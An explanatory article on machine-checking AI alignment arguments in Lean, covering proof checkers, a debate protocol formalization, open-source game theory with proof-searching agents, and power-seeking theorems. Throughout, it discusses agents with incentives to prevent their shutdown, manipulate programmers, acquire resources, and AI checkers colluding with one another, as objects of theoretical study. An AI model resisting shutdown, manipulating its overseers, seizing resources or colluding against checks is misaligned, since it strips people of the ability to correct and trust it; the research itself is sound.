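# Turning alignment arguments into machine-checkable theorems

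## What does a proof checker check when an alignment argument is formalized?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. In experimental work, researchers train a model, change something and measure the result. Conceptual work relies mainly on argument and definition, often about systems that do not exist yet. On power-seeking, Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, such as staying in existence, because those means serve a wide range of final goals. On corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to cooperate with correction, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argued in *Corrigibility* that an agent with almost any goals has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, because it can better achieve those goals if it keeps running. On goal-directedness,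 Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems able to improve themselves will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as numerical utility functions.

Arguments of this kind are hard to evaluate. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people check it. He counts mathematics as normal science because its methods of checking are strong and well established. He calls research conceptual when experiments and formal methods are not enough to evaluate it and people have to rely on "just thinking about it". His typical examples are philosophy and futurism, where he thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that if AI systems take over alignment research, systematic errors in such hard-to-judge tasks could go unnoticed and add up to a misleading case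 that a system is safe.

Turning an alignment argument into a theorem is appealing because it puts the claim, or some version of it, in the category where Carlsmith says strong checks exist, and software can now do the checking.

### Definitions, proofs and the kernel

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write definitions, statements and proofs as code, and checks every step of each proof. Most alignment work that involves a proof assistant uses Lean and its main mathematics library, mathlib, which already includes numbers, sets, probability and much else.

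A definition names a mathematical object, a statement makes a claim about such objects, and a proof derives the claim. *AIProver* (2026), a paper on translating mathematics into Lean automatically, explains that in Lean a theorem is a type and a proof is a term of that type. Lean therefore checks a proof much as a programming language checks that a variable declared as a whole number holds one. Writing a statement in Lean does not prove it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can define the statement 2+2=5 and give it a name.

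People rarely write proofs out in full. They write short commands called tactics, which find the small steps and assemble the complete proof. Tactics can have bugs, so a small core program called the kernel checks the finished proof and accepts or rejects it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as having the minimum machinery required to construct expressions in Lean's logic and check them. The kernel applies the same checks whether a mathematician, a tactic or a language model produced the proof. Proofs can also be checked with a second, independent checker, presented in *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), which can verify all of mathlib and runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the official one.

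Proofs in Lean start from axioms, statements that the checker accepts without proof. Three are standard. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks a member from any collection known to have one, and `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once they have been grouped together. Users can add more. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that false or contradictory axioms undermine the proofs built on them. In an alignment argument, somebody could write "sufficiently advanced agents seek power" as an axiom and derive alarming consequences from it, and the checker would accept them all.

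Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a proof that nobody has written yet, so people can outline a long argument and fill in the parts later. It uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which Lean's documentation says "can be used to prove anything". A reader can easily miss a `sorry` because, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor shows blue check marks beside a proved theorem even when an earlier result it depends on contains one. A reader can find it by running `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name, which lists every axiom the proof depends on, directly or indirectly. For an ordinary finished proof, the list contains no axioms beyond the standard three.

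### More options never hurt

One informal claim is that more options never hurt an agent that picks the best one. It is weaker than Bostrom's claim but related to it, since money, time and influence are largely ways of having options.

To state it mathematically, one needs a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that the agent prefers the outcome with the higher number. Let *u* be a utility function, let *S* be a finite set of options with at least one member, and let *T* be a finite set that contains everything in *S* and perhaps more. Then

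$$\max_{a \in S} u(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in T} u(a).$$

The proof takes two steps. The best option in *S* is also in *T*, and the maximum utility over *T* is at least the utility of any option in *T*. If tea is worth 3 and coffee 5, the agent gets 5. Adding juice raises this to 7 if juice is worth 7 and leaves it at 5 if juice is worth 4, and no value for juice brings it below 5.

In Lean, with mathlib, it looks like this:

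```lean
import Mathlib

theorem more_options {A : Type} (u : A → ℝ) (S T : Finset A)
    (hS : S.Nonempty) (hST : S ⊆ T) :
    S.sup' hS u ≤ T.sup' (hS.mono hST) u := by
  apply Finset.sup'_le
  intro a ha
  exact Finset.le_sup' u (hST ha)
```

The part before `:= by` is the statement. It introduces a type `A` of options, a function `u` from options to real numbers, and two finite sets, *S* and *T*. The assumption `hS` is that *S* has a member, and `hST` is that *S* lies inside *T*. `S.sup' hS u` is the largest value of `u` on *S*. The last three lines are the proof, which bounds this largest value by bounding the value of each member `a` of *S*, using the fact that `a` also lies in *T*.

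The assumption `hS` is there because an empty set has no best option. Mathlib's `Finset.max` instead adds an extra bottom value and returns it for the empty set. Either approach would work here, but the code has to handle the case of an agent with no options, which the English sentence doesn't mention.

The kernel checks that the inequality follows from the two assumptions, with no step missing. It does not check that `A` represents options or that `u` represents what an agent wants. The reader supplies that interpretation. If we renamed the theorem `tallest_tree` and read `A` as trees and `u` as height, the same proof would establish that the tallest tree in a forest is at least as tall as the tallest tree in any part of it.

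The theorem also leaves out most of what makes the informal claim worth arguing about. Gaining options usually means giving something up. If reaching *T* lowers utility by *c*, then either max *u* over *S* or (max *u* over *T*) − *c* can be larger. An agent that gives up 1 unit of utility to add juice worth 4 to a set whose best drink is worth 5 ends up with 4 instead of 5. The agent also has to find the best option, which may be easy with three drinks and infeasible with a trillion plans.

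Other people also react when an option is added. A night clerk who can't open the safe is hardly worth threatening. If the clerk has the combination, a robber has a reason to turn up, and even the clerk's best choice may then be worse than a quiet night. This is not a counterexample to the theorem, because the same *u* appears on both sides of the inequality, so the theorem assumes that enlarging the set doesn't change the value of the old options. The clerk's case breaks that assumption. Finding exactly where an assumption is made is a benefit of formalizing, and it comes from writing the statement, before anyone runs the kernel.

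Finally, "never hurts" is weaker than "helps". The inequality allows equality, so it gives an agent no reason to seek more options, and an argument that AI systems will seek power needs such a reason.

### Agents that act over time

Arguments about power and shutdown concern agents that make many choices in sequence, often with uncertain results. The usual assumption under uncertainty is that an agent maximizes expected utility. Such an agent averages the utilities of each action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the action with the highest average.

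For sequences of choices, the standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and for each state and action the probabilities of the possible next states. A reward function *R* attaches a number to each state, and the agent collects that number whenever it is there. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy is one that gains the most expected discounted reward that the MDP allows. The optimal value *V\** of a state *s*, meaning what an optimal policy earns from there on, satisfies

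$$V^*(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s').$$

The agent collects the reward in its current state, then takes the action whose possible next states have the highest average value. The discounted total reward is a utility function that ranks whole histories of states. The maximum over actions is the same operation as in the tea-and-coffee example, which is why LeanDojo's *Finset Suprema Helpers* collects small facts about `sup'` for use in Lean proofs about MDPs.

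Suppose a robot has two states, running and off. While running, it can keep running or switch itself off permanently. If it earns 1 per step while running and 0 while off, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, then running forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Switching off at once earns only the current step's 1, so the optimal policy is to keep running. If the rewards are swapped, running forever is worth 0 and switching off at once is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the optimal policy is to switch off. The robot's abilities and surroundings are the same in both cases. A theorem about survival or power therefore has to cover many reward functions together. Turner and colleagues defined POWER for this purpose, as a measure of a state's average value over many possible reward functions.

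### Adequacy, faithfulness and the real system

The kernel can accept the formal version of an argument about AI even if the mathematical definition doesn't capture the informal idea, the code doesn't match the written mathematics, or the model doesn't match real AI systems.

A definition is adequate if it captures the informal idea it stands for. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that one of their formal conditions falls short of this. The condition is meant to represent an agent manipulating its programmers into leaving the shutdown button alone. An action meets it if, compared with some default action, it does worse on the agent's ordinary goals but makes a press of the button less likely. They note that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An agent that takes extra trouble to make its subsystems corrigible, and thereby reassures its programmers, meets the condition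 without manipulating anyone, and many manipulative actions do not meet it. The proof still holds because the theorem needs only one manipulative action that meets the condition, but a reader who took the condition as a definition of manipulation would misinterpret the theorem. A proof assistant cannot detect this kind of mistake, though there are other ways to test whether a definition is adequate.

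Code is faithful if it states the same thing as the written mathematics it translates. Tiny errors can make it unfaithful. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes how an AI system can translate "3/2 = 1.5" without specifying the kind of number. Lean then treats the numbers as natural numbers, for which division drops the remainder, and the result is the provable statement 3/2 = 1. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler case from a project on arithmetic progressions. The original theorem requires a single constant that works for every set and every size, but the Lean version lets the constant depend on the set and size, which is a weaker claim. The Lean proof was also unfinished, but finishing it would not have fixed the statement. Code can also be vacuous, meaning that it is true only because nothing meets its conditions or because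 it requires nothing.

Stricter checking does not close this gap. The most demanding procedure in the Lean Language Reference, meant for proofs whose authors may be trying to cheat, rebuilds the proof in isolation and compares the proved statement with a trusted copy. The manual lists as one remaining assumption that the trusted copy contains no human error, so someone still has to read the statement.

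That reader can at least skip most of the proofs, because the kernel has checked them, but still has to review the statement and every definition its meaning depends on. Yanahama and Sannai built a tool that extracts these. For one theorem about Brownian motion, it cut the number of the project's own declarations needing review from 227 to 14, but in a cryptography project with many definitions the average reduction was only 27 percent. Alignment theorems are probably more like the cryptography project, because terms such as "agent", "shutdown" and "manipulation" are not in mathlib and each needs its own definition.

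Even if the definitions are adequate and the code is faithful, the theorem is only about a model of the system of interest. In the shutdown model of Soares and colleagues, which has three time steps, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. They write that they do not expect to attach literal shutdown buttons to real agents, and that they study the problem as a small model of corrigibility in general. A theorem about optimal policies applies to a trained neural network only to the extent that the network behaves like an optimal policy for some reward function of the relevant kind. Whether it does is an empirical question that Lean cannot check, because Lean has no access to the network.

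### Proving a claim and verifying a program

Formal proof is also used to verify software, which is easily confused with formalizing an alignment argument when people talk about "verified AI". In software verification, the theorem is about one particular program. A specification states what the program should do, for instance that a sorting program returns the same items in ascending order, and the proof shows that the program meets it on every input. A later version of *Lean4Lean* applies this to proof checking itself by including a proof that parts of the kernel are correct. The specification can still be wrong, but the theorem describes the program that actually runs, assuming the compiler and hardware work correctly.

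A theorem in conceptual alignment work usually applies to every agent that meets a definition, and it does not certify any particular product. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) blurs this distinction. It presents a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a classic result on when an agent's preferences among gambles amount to maximizing expected utility, and promotes the proof as a foundation for AI alignment from which developers could extract verified alignment mechanisms. But the theorem holds for any preferences that satisfy its conditions, including those of an agent that wants something terrible. Verifying that a trained model is aligned would require writing a specification of "aligned" that covers the model's behavior, then proving that the model's learned weights meet it. Writing that specification raises the full adequacy problem again.

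## Which alignment results have been checked by machine?

Few theorems about AI alignment have been checked with a proof assistant. The two most developed cases, both in Lean, are a protocol for debates between AI systems, which a group at Google DeepMind formalized in 2023, and a set of results about programs that read each other's source code, which were formalized in 2026.

### Debate

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides who wins. The judge may be unable to follow the whole argument, but each debater has a reason to point out the flaw in the other's case, so the judge may need to check only that part.

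Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and supported it with a theorem. They modeled the judge as a program that runs in time polynomial in the length of the question. Optimal debaters can convince such a judge of any true statement in PSPACE, a class that probably includes many problems far too hard for the judge alone. But the theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and that their arguments involve no randomness. An honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the question, which quickly becomes infeasible. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. "Doubly-efficient" means that the protocol limits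 the honest debater's work as well as the judge's.

In their model, the debaters disagree about the result of a long computation that repeatedly requires human judgments. For example, the decision to fund a research proposal might depend on a thousand small questions, each of which depends on earlier answers. A person could answer any one of them, but nobody has time for all thousand. The model represents human judgment by an oracle, a computer science term for a box that returns answers without revealing how it produced them. This oracle is random, so it might return "yes" to a given question 80 percent of the time.

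Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, gives the Lean code for the protocol. It has three players: Alice, who argues for "yes", Bob, who argues for "no", and Vera, the verifier. Each step works like this:

1. Alice looks at the answers so far and states a probability *p* that the oracle would answer the next question with "yes".
2. Bob looks at the same answers and at *p*, and accepts or rejects *p*.
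3. If Bob accepts, the protocol flips a coin that lands on "yes" with probability *p*, adds the result to the list of answers and moves on to the next step.
4. If Bob rejects, Vera checks *p* and the debate ends. Alice wins if Vera accepts *p*, and Bob wins if she doesn't.

If Bob never rejects, the last coin flip decides the debate.

Vera does less work than Alice and Bob because she acts at most once. In a computation with a thousand steps, she has to estimate at most one probability, while Alice and Bob have to estimate one at every step. A query to the oracle returns only "yes" or "no", so they estimate each probability by asking repeatedly. If the true probability is 0.2 and Alice claims 0.9, a few dozen queries are enough for Bob to notice the error and for Vera to confirm it.

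Small lies are harder to deal with. Estimates from samples are never exact, so Vera has to tolerate small errors, and a dishonest Alice can change every probability by an amount too small to catch. Suppose the computation answers "yes" only if the oracle says "yes" a hundred times in a row, and the oracle always does. If Alice lowers each probability from 1 to 0.99, the probability of a final "yes" drops to about 0.37.

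The theorem therefore covers only computations that don't amplify small errors too much. A computation is *K*-Lipschitz if changing the oracle's probabilities by at most ε changes the probability of the final "yes" by at most *K*ε. In the example with a hundred questions, *K* is 100, so to keep the final error below 0.1, each probability must be accurate to within 0.001. That takes on the order of a million queries per probability, compared with about a hundred if *K* were 1.

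The theorem starts from a yes-or-no problem that a *K*-Lipschitz randomized computation with an oracle solves in time *T*. It states that a debate protocol exists for the same problem, with limits on the running time of the debaters and the verifier, and with two guarantees:

- **Completeness:** if the right answer is "yes", an honest Alice wins with at least a fixed probability *c*, whatever Bob does.
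- **Soundness:** if the right answer is "no", an honest Bob wins with at least a fixed probability *s*, whatever Alice does.

Neither guarantee can hold with certainty, because the computation is random and samples are sometimes unrepresentative. If *c* and *s* are above one half, repeating the debate and taking the majority result moves both closer to 1.

The Lean version proves a little less than the written theorem about the resources a debate uses. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's documentation, explains that the Lean proof concentrates on correctness. It leaves out memory use and counts only oracle queries as time. But its definition of Lipschitz fixes more in advance than the paper's does, which makes the condition easier to meet and the theorem slightly stronger. These differences probably matter most to readers who want to know how much time and memory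 a debate takes, since a computation that makes few queries can still be slow.

Irving described the result as a "fairly simple theorem" and the underlying paper as "just a baby step". He formalized it partly for fun and partly to learn the differences between Lean 3 and Lean 4. Because the theorem is so simple, the kernel's acceptance of the proof adds only a little confidence. The code may be more useful as a base for later results. Irving expects some of these to need several oracles, for instance to represent heuristics that a machine has and a human lacks.

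The larger doubts about debate concern the formal model. In the Lean code, Alice can only state a number. She can't flatter Vera or word a question misleadingly, because the oracle's answer depends only on the list of earlier answers. Real debaters would use language, and a judge might believe a well-phrased falsehood. The theorem doesn't cover that case because the model can't express it.

The theorem also needs a fixed computation whose result counts as the right answer, and many questions lack one. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a planned dam will survive a flood, and can simulate the water on a grid of one-meter or one-centimeter cells. A finer grid is more trustworthy, but no particular grid defines the truth, and a grid so fine that nobody would question it may be too slow even for the debaters. The engineer therefore picks a grid that seems fine enough, and the formal model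 doesn't include that choice.

It may be possible to make the choice of cell size part of the debate. Each debater could name a size and claim that every simulation with smaller cells will support its side. The judge would adopt the smaller of the two sizes, and the debaters would then argue about that one finite simulation. If someone can get the incentives right, this would extend debate to questions where the answer eventually stops changing as the computation gets longer. It wouldn't obviously help with a question like whether a research plan is wise, where nobody knows what the longer computation would be.

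### Programs that read each other's code

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator loses 1. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. Two players who follow this reasoning get 0 each, although they would have gotten 2 each if both had cooperated.

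In open-source game theory, the players are programs, and each receives the other's source code before it moves. A simple program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate, and neither programmer gains by submitting a different program. But a single extra space in one copy makes them both defect. A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does, but if both programs try this, neither will ever finish.

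*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that cooperates if there is a proof in Peano Arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Peano Arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, and it can describe programs because a number can encode any piece of code. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

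What FairBot does against a copy of itself is much less clear. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can prove that the first will, and so on. The two copies do cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members were asked a version of this question. After a few minutes of discussion, about 95 percent guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

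### Löb's theorem and why the copies cooperate

For any statement *C*, write □*C* for the statement "there is a proof of *C*". Löb's theorem applies to any proof system that includes Peano Arithmetic:

$$\text{if the system proves } \Box C \to C, \text{ then it proves } C.$$

The formula □*C* → *C* means that if *C* has a proof, then *C* is true. By Löb's theorem, a proof system can prove this formula only for statements *C* that it can also prove. For example, if *C* is the false statement 0 = 1, the formula amounts to "there is no proof of 0 = 1", which means that the system is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency therefore also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

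The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Construct a sentence Ψ for which the system proves Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → *C*). In words, Ψ is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then *C*". A standard result on self-reference guarantees that such a sentence exists.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can verify that proof, so it also proves □Ψ. From Ψ and □Ψ it derives *C*. A proof of Ψ would therefore lead to a proof of *C*, and the system can follow this reasoning, so it proves □Ψ → □*C*.
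3. By assumption, the system proves □*C* → *C*. Together with step 2, this gives □Ψ → *C*.
4. But □Ψ → *C* is equivalent to Ψ, so the system has now proved Ψ.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, the system proves □Ψ, and step 3 then gives *C*.

Now take two copies of FairBot. Let *A* be the statement that the first copy cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The first copy cooperates if there is a proof of *B*, so □*B* → *A*. In the same way, □*A* → *B*. A proof of "*A* and *B*" contains a proof of each half, which gives

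$$\Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B).$$

Peano Arithmetic can prove this line from the code of the two programs. The line is also the condition in Löb's theorem, with "*A* and *B*" in place of *C*. So Peano Arithmetic proves that both copies cooperate, which means that both searches succeed and both copies do cooperate. The copies need not share any code, and can even be written in different programming languages, because the argument uses only what each program does when it finds a proof. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished draft.

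Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection would have been just as consistent. They do so because they look for proofs of cooperation and cooperate when they find one, so a proof that they cooperate makes them cooperate. Critch and colleagues found that programs that look for proofs of defection instead end up defecting against each other.

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates and that FairBot could safely exploit. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot. The additional proof has to come from a stronger system, Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Showing that FairBot defects against a defector requires showing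 that FairBot finds no proof that the defector cooperates. Peano Arithmetic can't show this because it can't prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent system would prove everything.

Two of the paper's six authors also wrote a program that checks the paper's results by computing what such agents do against each other. This was an early machine check, though a different kind from Lean's. It calculates outcomes for one family of agents, and readers have to trust the program.

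### Limited searches

FairBot searches through infinitely many possible proofs, which no real program can do. Barasz and colleagues expected their results to carry over to limited searches. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) supplied the tool for this, a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length.

Critch and colleagues used it to study two programs that search for proofs of at most *k* characters. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with this limit. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. CupodBot, "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Against a program that always defects, CupodBot with a limit of a billion characters finds the proof and defects. With a limit of 10, it cooperates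 and loses, because the proof doesn't fit in 10 characters.

Here □ₖ*C* means that *C* has a proof of at most *k* characters, and *p*[*k*] is a statement about programs with budget *k*. The bounded theorem, in the form needed here, is that if the system proves □ₖ*p*[*k*] → *p*[*k*] for all large *k*, then it also proves *p*[*k*] for all large *k*, using one general proof of fixed length. Applying that proof to a particular budget means writing *k* into it, which takes only about as many characters as *k* has digits. When *k* is large enough, the finished proof fits within the budget and the program finds it.

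DupocBot therefore cooperates with its copy. CupodBot, for the same reason, defects against its copy: a proof that it defects would make it defect, so such a proof exists. The program that gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt does worse against itself than the suspicious one. For sufficiently large budgets, the outcomes are as follows, with the action of the program on the left given first (C for cooperate, D for defect):

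| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| **DefectBot** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| **DupocBot** | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| **CupodBot** | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D |

One entry in this table was still a conjecture in 2022. Critch and colleagues expected DupocBot to defect against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperated, but they couldn't prove it. The two programs look like mirror images, with C and D exchanged. If they were exact mirror images, they would have to act in opposite ways, and DupocBot would have to be the one that defects because nobody can exploit it. But the symmetry isn't guaranteed inside the proof checker, where "cooperate" and "defect" are symbols with some encoding, and a proof about one might be longer than the matching proof about the other.

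### What the Lean versions added

At least three Lean projects addressed this subject in 2026. *Formalized Agent Foundations*, a library by Berns, covers the agents of Barasz and colleagues with unlimited searches. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers limited searches. It defines nine programs and proves what happens in all 45 pairings, including each program against itself. The most extensive project, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), also covers limited searches. Both projects on limited searches are presented as the first of their kind.

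Critch and colleagues left their proof system unspecified and listed conditions it should satisfy. Duclaux and colleagues had to specify one, and they chose it so that the mirror argument would work. Their system is Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for "cooperate" and one for "defect", and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of exactly the same length.

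This takes some care, because sentences about programs refer to them by number, and exchanging the two symbols doesn't change an ordinary number. Duclaux and colleagues therefore built the names of programs out of the two symbols, so that the exchange turns the name of DupocBot into the name of CupodBot. With that in place, the argument is short:

1. Suppose DupocBot does *a* against CupodBot, and CupodBot does *b* against DupocBot.
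2. Exchange C and D in both programs. DupocBot becomes CupodBot and the other way round. Every search succeeds or fails as before, so each action turns into its opposite.
3. The program that is now CupodBot does the opposite of *a*. But CupodBot does *b*, so *b* is the opposite of *a*.
4. Exactly one of the two programs cooperates. It can't be DupocBot, because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

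The result holds for every budget. It settles the conjecture for this proof system, but not for all the systems that Critch and colleagues had in mind. If an axiom instead fixed "cooperate" as 0 and "defect" as 1, exchanging the symbols would make that axiom false, and the argument would need repair.

Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the 2022 paper's treatment of DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues gave its behavior against CooperateBot, which never defects, as an easy exercise with the answer that both cooperate. In fact, DIMCID defects against every opponent when its budget is large enough. In formal logic, "if *X* then *Y*" is true whenever *X* is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects is also a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", and finding that proof makes DIMCID defect. By Löb's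 theorem, the proof exists for large enough budgets.

The program's name suggests a sensible policy of striking first against those who would exploit you, but its code amounts to "always defect". The argument showing this takes only a few lines and is easy to follow without a computer. Still, a formal project has to supply a theorem for each pairing, even the easy ones, which probably makes such mistakes harder to miss. The correction also answered another of the 2022 open problems, because DupocBot defects against any program that always defects.

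Some outcomes remain unknown, such as whether DupocBot cooperates with CupodTrollBot, a program that Duclaux and colleagues named. CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CupodBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent's code is identical to CupodBot's, and cooperates if it finds none. It finds none against DupocBot, so it cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate only if it can prove this, which requires a proof of at most *k* characters that a search through all proofs of at most *k* characters will fail.

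A proof that a search failed may be too long to fit within that search's own budget. For example, a program might search for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperate if it finds one, and defect otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would have established something false. So the program defects, but no proof of this fits within the budget. A short proof that the search failed would also prove that the program defects, so no such short proof can exist.

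Of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied under full transparency, 69 have a definite answer. They trace the other nine to a question in logic about the length of the shortest proof, within a system, that no proof of at most *n* characters leads to a contradiction. The system can always prove this for a given *n* by checking all the cases, but that proof is far too long. Friedman and Pudlák showed decades ago that the length must be at least some small power of *n*, but whether a proof of length about *n* exists is still open. For each of the nine pairings, Lean checked a conditional theorem that gives one outcome if the short proof exists and another if it doesn't. For example, DupocBot cooperates with CupodTrollBot if the proof exists and defects if not.

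The development is about 159,000 lines of Lean, mostly written by AI systems, with no unfinished proofs and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. About 96,000 of those lines prove that the system can verify any proof without needing a vastly longer one. Critch and colleagues had assumed this, with the length of the verifying proof growing in proportion to that of the original. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough.

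A reader doesn't have to go through all this to trust the results. The statements rest on ten definitions, such as the length of a proof and what it means for a program to play an action, and on Foundation, an existing Lean library of mathematical logic. FormalizedFormalLogic, the organization behind that library, also maintains *ProvabilityLogic*, a separate Lean package for the kind of logic in which Löb's theorem is a basic law. Duclaux and colleagues also apply their framework to collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another. In their simplified models, programs generally cooperate more when they have more information about each other.

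### Why this subject formalizes well

Soares and colleagues had to invent a mathematical condition to stand for manipulation, and they conceded that it doesn't match the ordinary idea. Barasz and colleagues had much less to translate. They asked what a program does if it searches for proofs about another program. Logicians have had exact definitions of "program" and "proof" since the 1930s, so the formal question is nearly the same as the informal one. Ordinary words like "if" caused the trouble, as with DIMCID.

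Debate is somewhere in between. Its protocol is a set of rules that translates easily into code, but the oracle is a crude substitute for a person.

The difficulty returns when someone applies the theorems about programs to anything else. Critch and colleagues suggest that two companies could inspect each other's policies and staff, then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. If each company is disposed to cooperate once it is convinced that the other will, the statement could make itself true, much as the proof does for DupocBot. But companies don't search for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, and the theorem doesn't establish how closely they must resemble a program that does. Neural networks raise a similar problem. Their weights can be read, but nobody knows how to use them to prove that a large language model will cooperate in a given situation. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge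 the gap between their small programs and such models.

The programs themselves are hard to run because, as written, they go through all strings up to the budget, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. The Lean project proves how these searches would turn out without running them. Critch and colleagues respond to the worry about efficiency by saying that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs happened to try the right proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a version with a smarter search could reach cooperation on an ordinary computer, and leave building one as an open problem.

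### Other checked results

Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* contains a Lean proof of Aumann's agreement theorem. The theorem concerns two ideal reasoners who start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. If their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end, then the two probabilities must be equal. The paper also proves a variant that replaces knowledge with belief to at least some degree *p*. Because the theorem describes ideal reasoners in general, it bears on alignment only indirectly.

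Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* addresses the same problem as open-source game theory without having agents read each other's code. It studies stag hunts, games in which cooperating is best if everyone does it but risky if others might not. Agents declare whether they will cooperate, and software holds them to it. Ondras proves in Lean that declaring cooperation is then never worse than declaring defection, and sometimes better. The proof assumes a trusted source that reports truthfully. The Lean code states this assumption explicitly and includes one example that meets it and one that doesn't, which shows that the assumption can be met but doesn't hold automatically. Whether a real system could supply such a source depends on hardware and identity checks, for which Ondras offers only a design sketch.

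The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem on expected utility also has a Lean proof, as mentioned earlier.

The theorems closest to the classic worries about AI seem to be missing from this list. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about agents that try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, and several papers prove theorems about power-seeking. All of these proofs are ordinary written ones. As of October 2026, no machine-checked version of either group appears to be widely known, though one may exist in a personal repository, as Berns's library does.

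## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would have reasons to keep themselves running, protect their goals from change and gather resources. A system that makes paperclips would do this even if nobody designed it to value survival, because it predicts that doing so will produce more paperclips. Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that these behaviors help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

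Proving a claim like this requires defining power or resources and replacing both "wide ranges" with something exact. The theorems differ mainly in how they do that.

### Taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) made the first formal attempt in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent splits its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is a sum with one term for each region's final state, and the agent follows a strategy that maximizes this sum.

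Suppose a robot wants to light up a town and is indifferent to the forest next to it. Using only what it finds in the town, it can reach a utility of 10. In the forest it could run a sawmill that gives back at each step whatever resources it used and also produces extra wood, which would let the robot reach 14 in the town. The main theorem then implies that every optimal strategy includes at least one action that produces new resources in the forest. In the proof, the forest adds the same constant to the utility of every strategy, because the robot is indifferent to it. Running the sawmill therefore gives 14 plus that constant, while any strategy that takes nothing from the forest gives at most 10 plus the constant.

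Another theorem covers agents that care a little about the forest. If the best and worst states of the forest differ by 3 units of utility, the gain of 4 units in the town still outweighs any damage to the forest, and the conclusion holds. If they differ by 5, the theorem no longer applies, and the robot might leave the forest alone.

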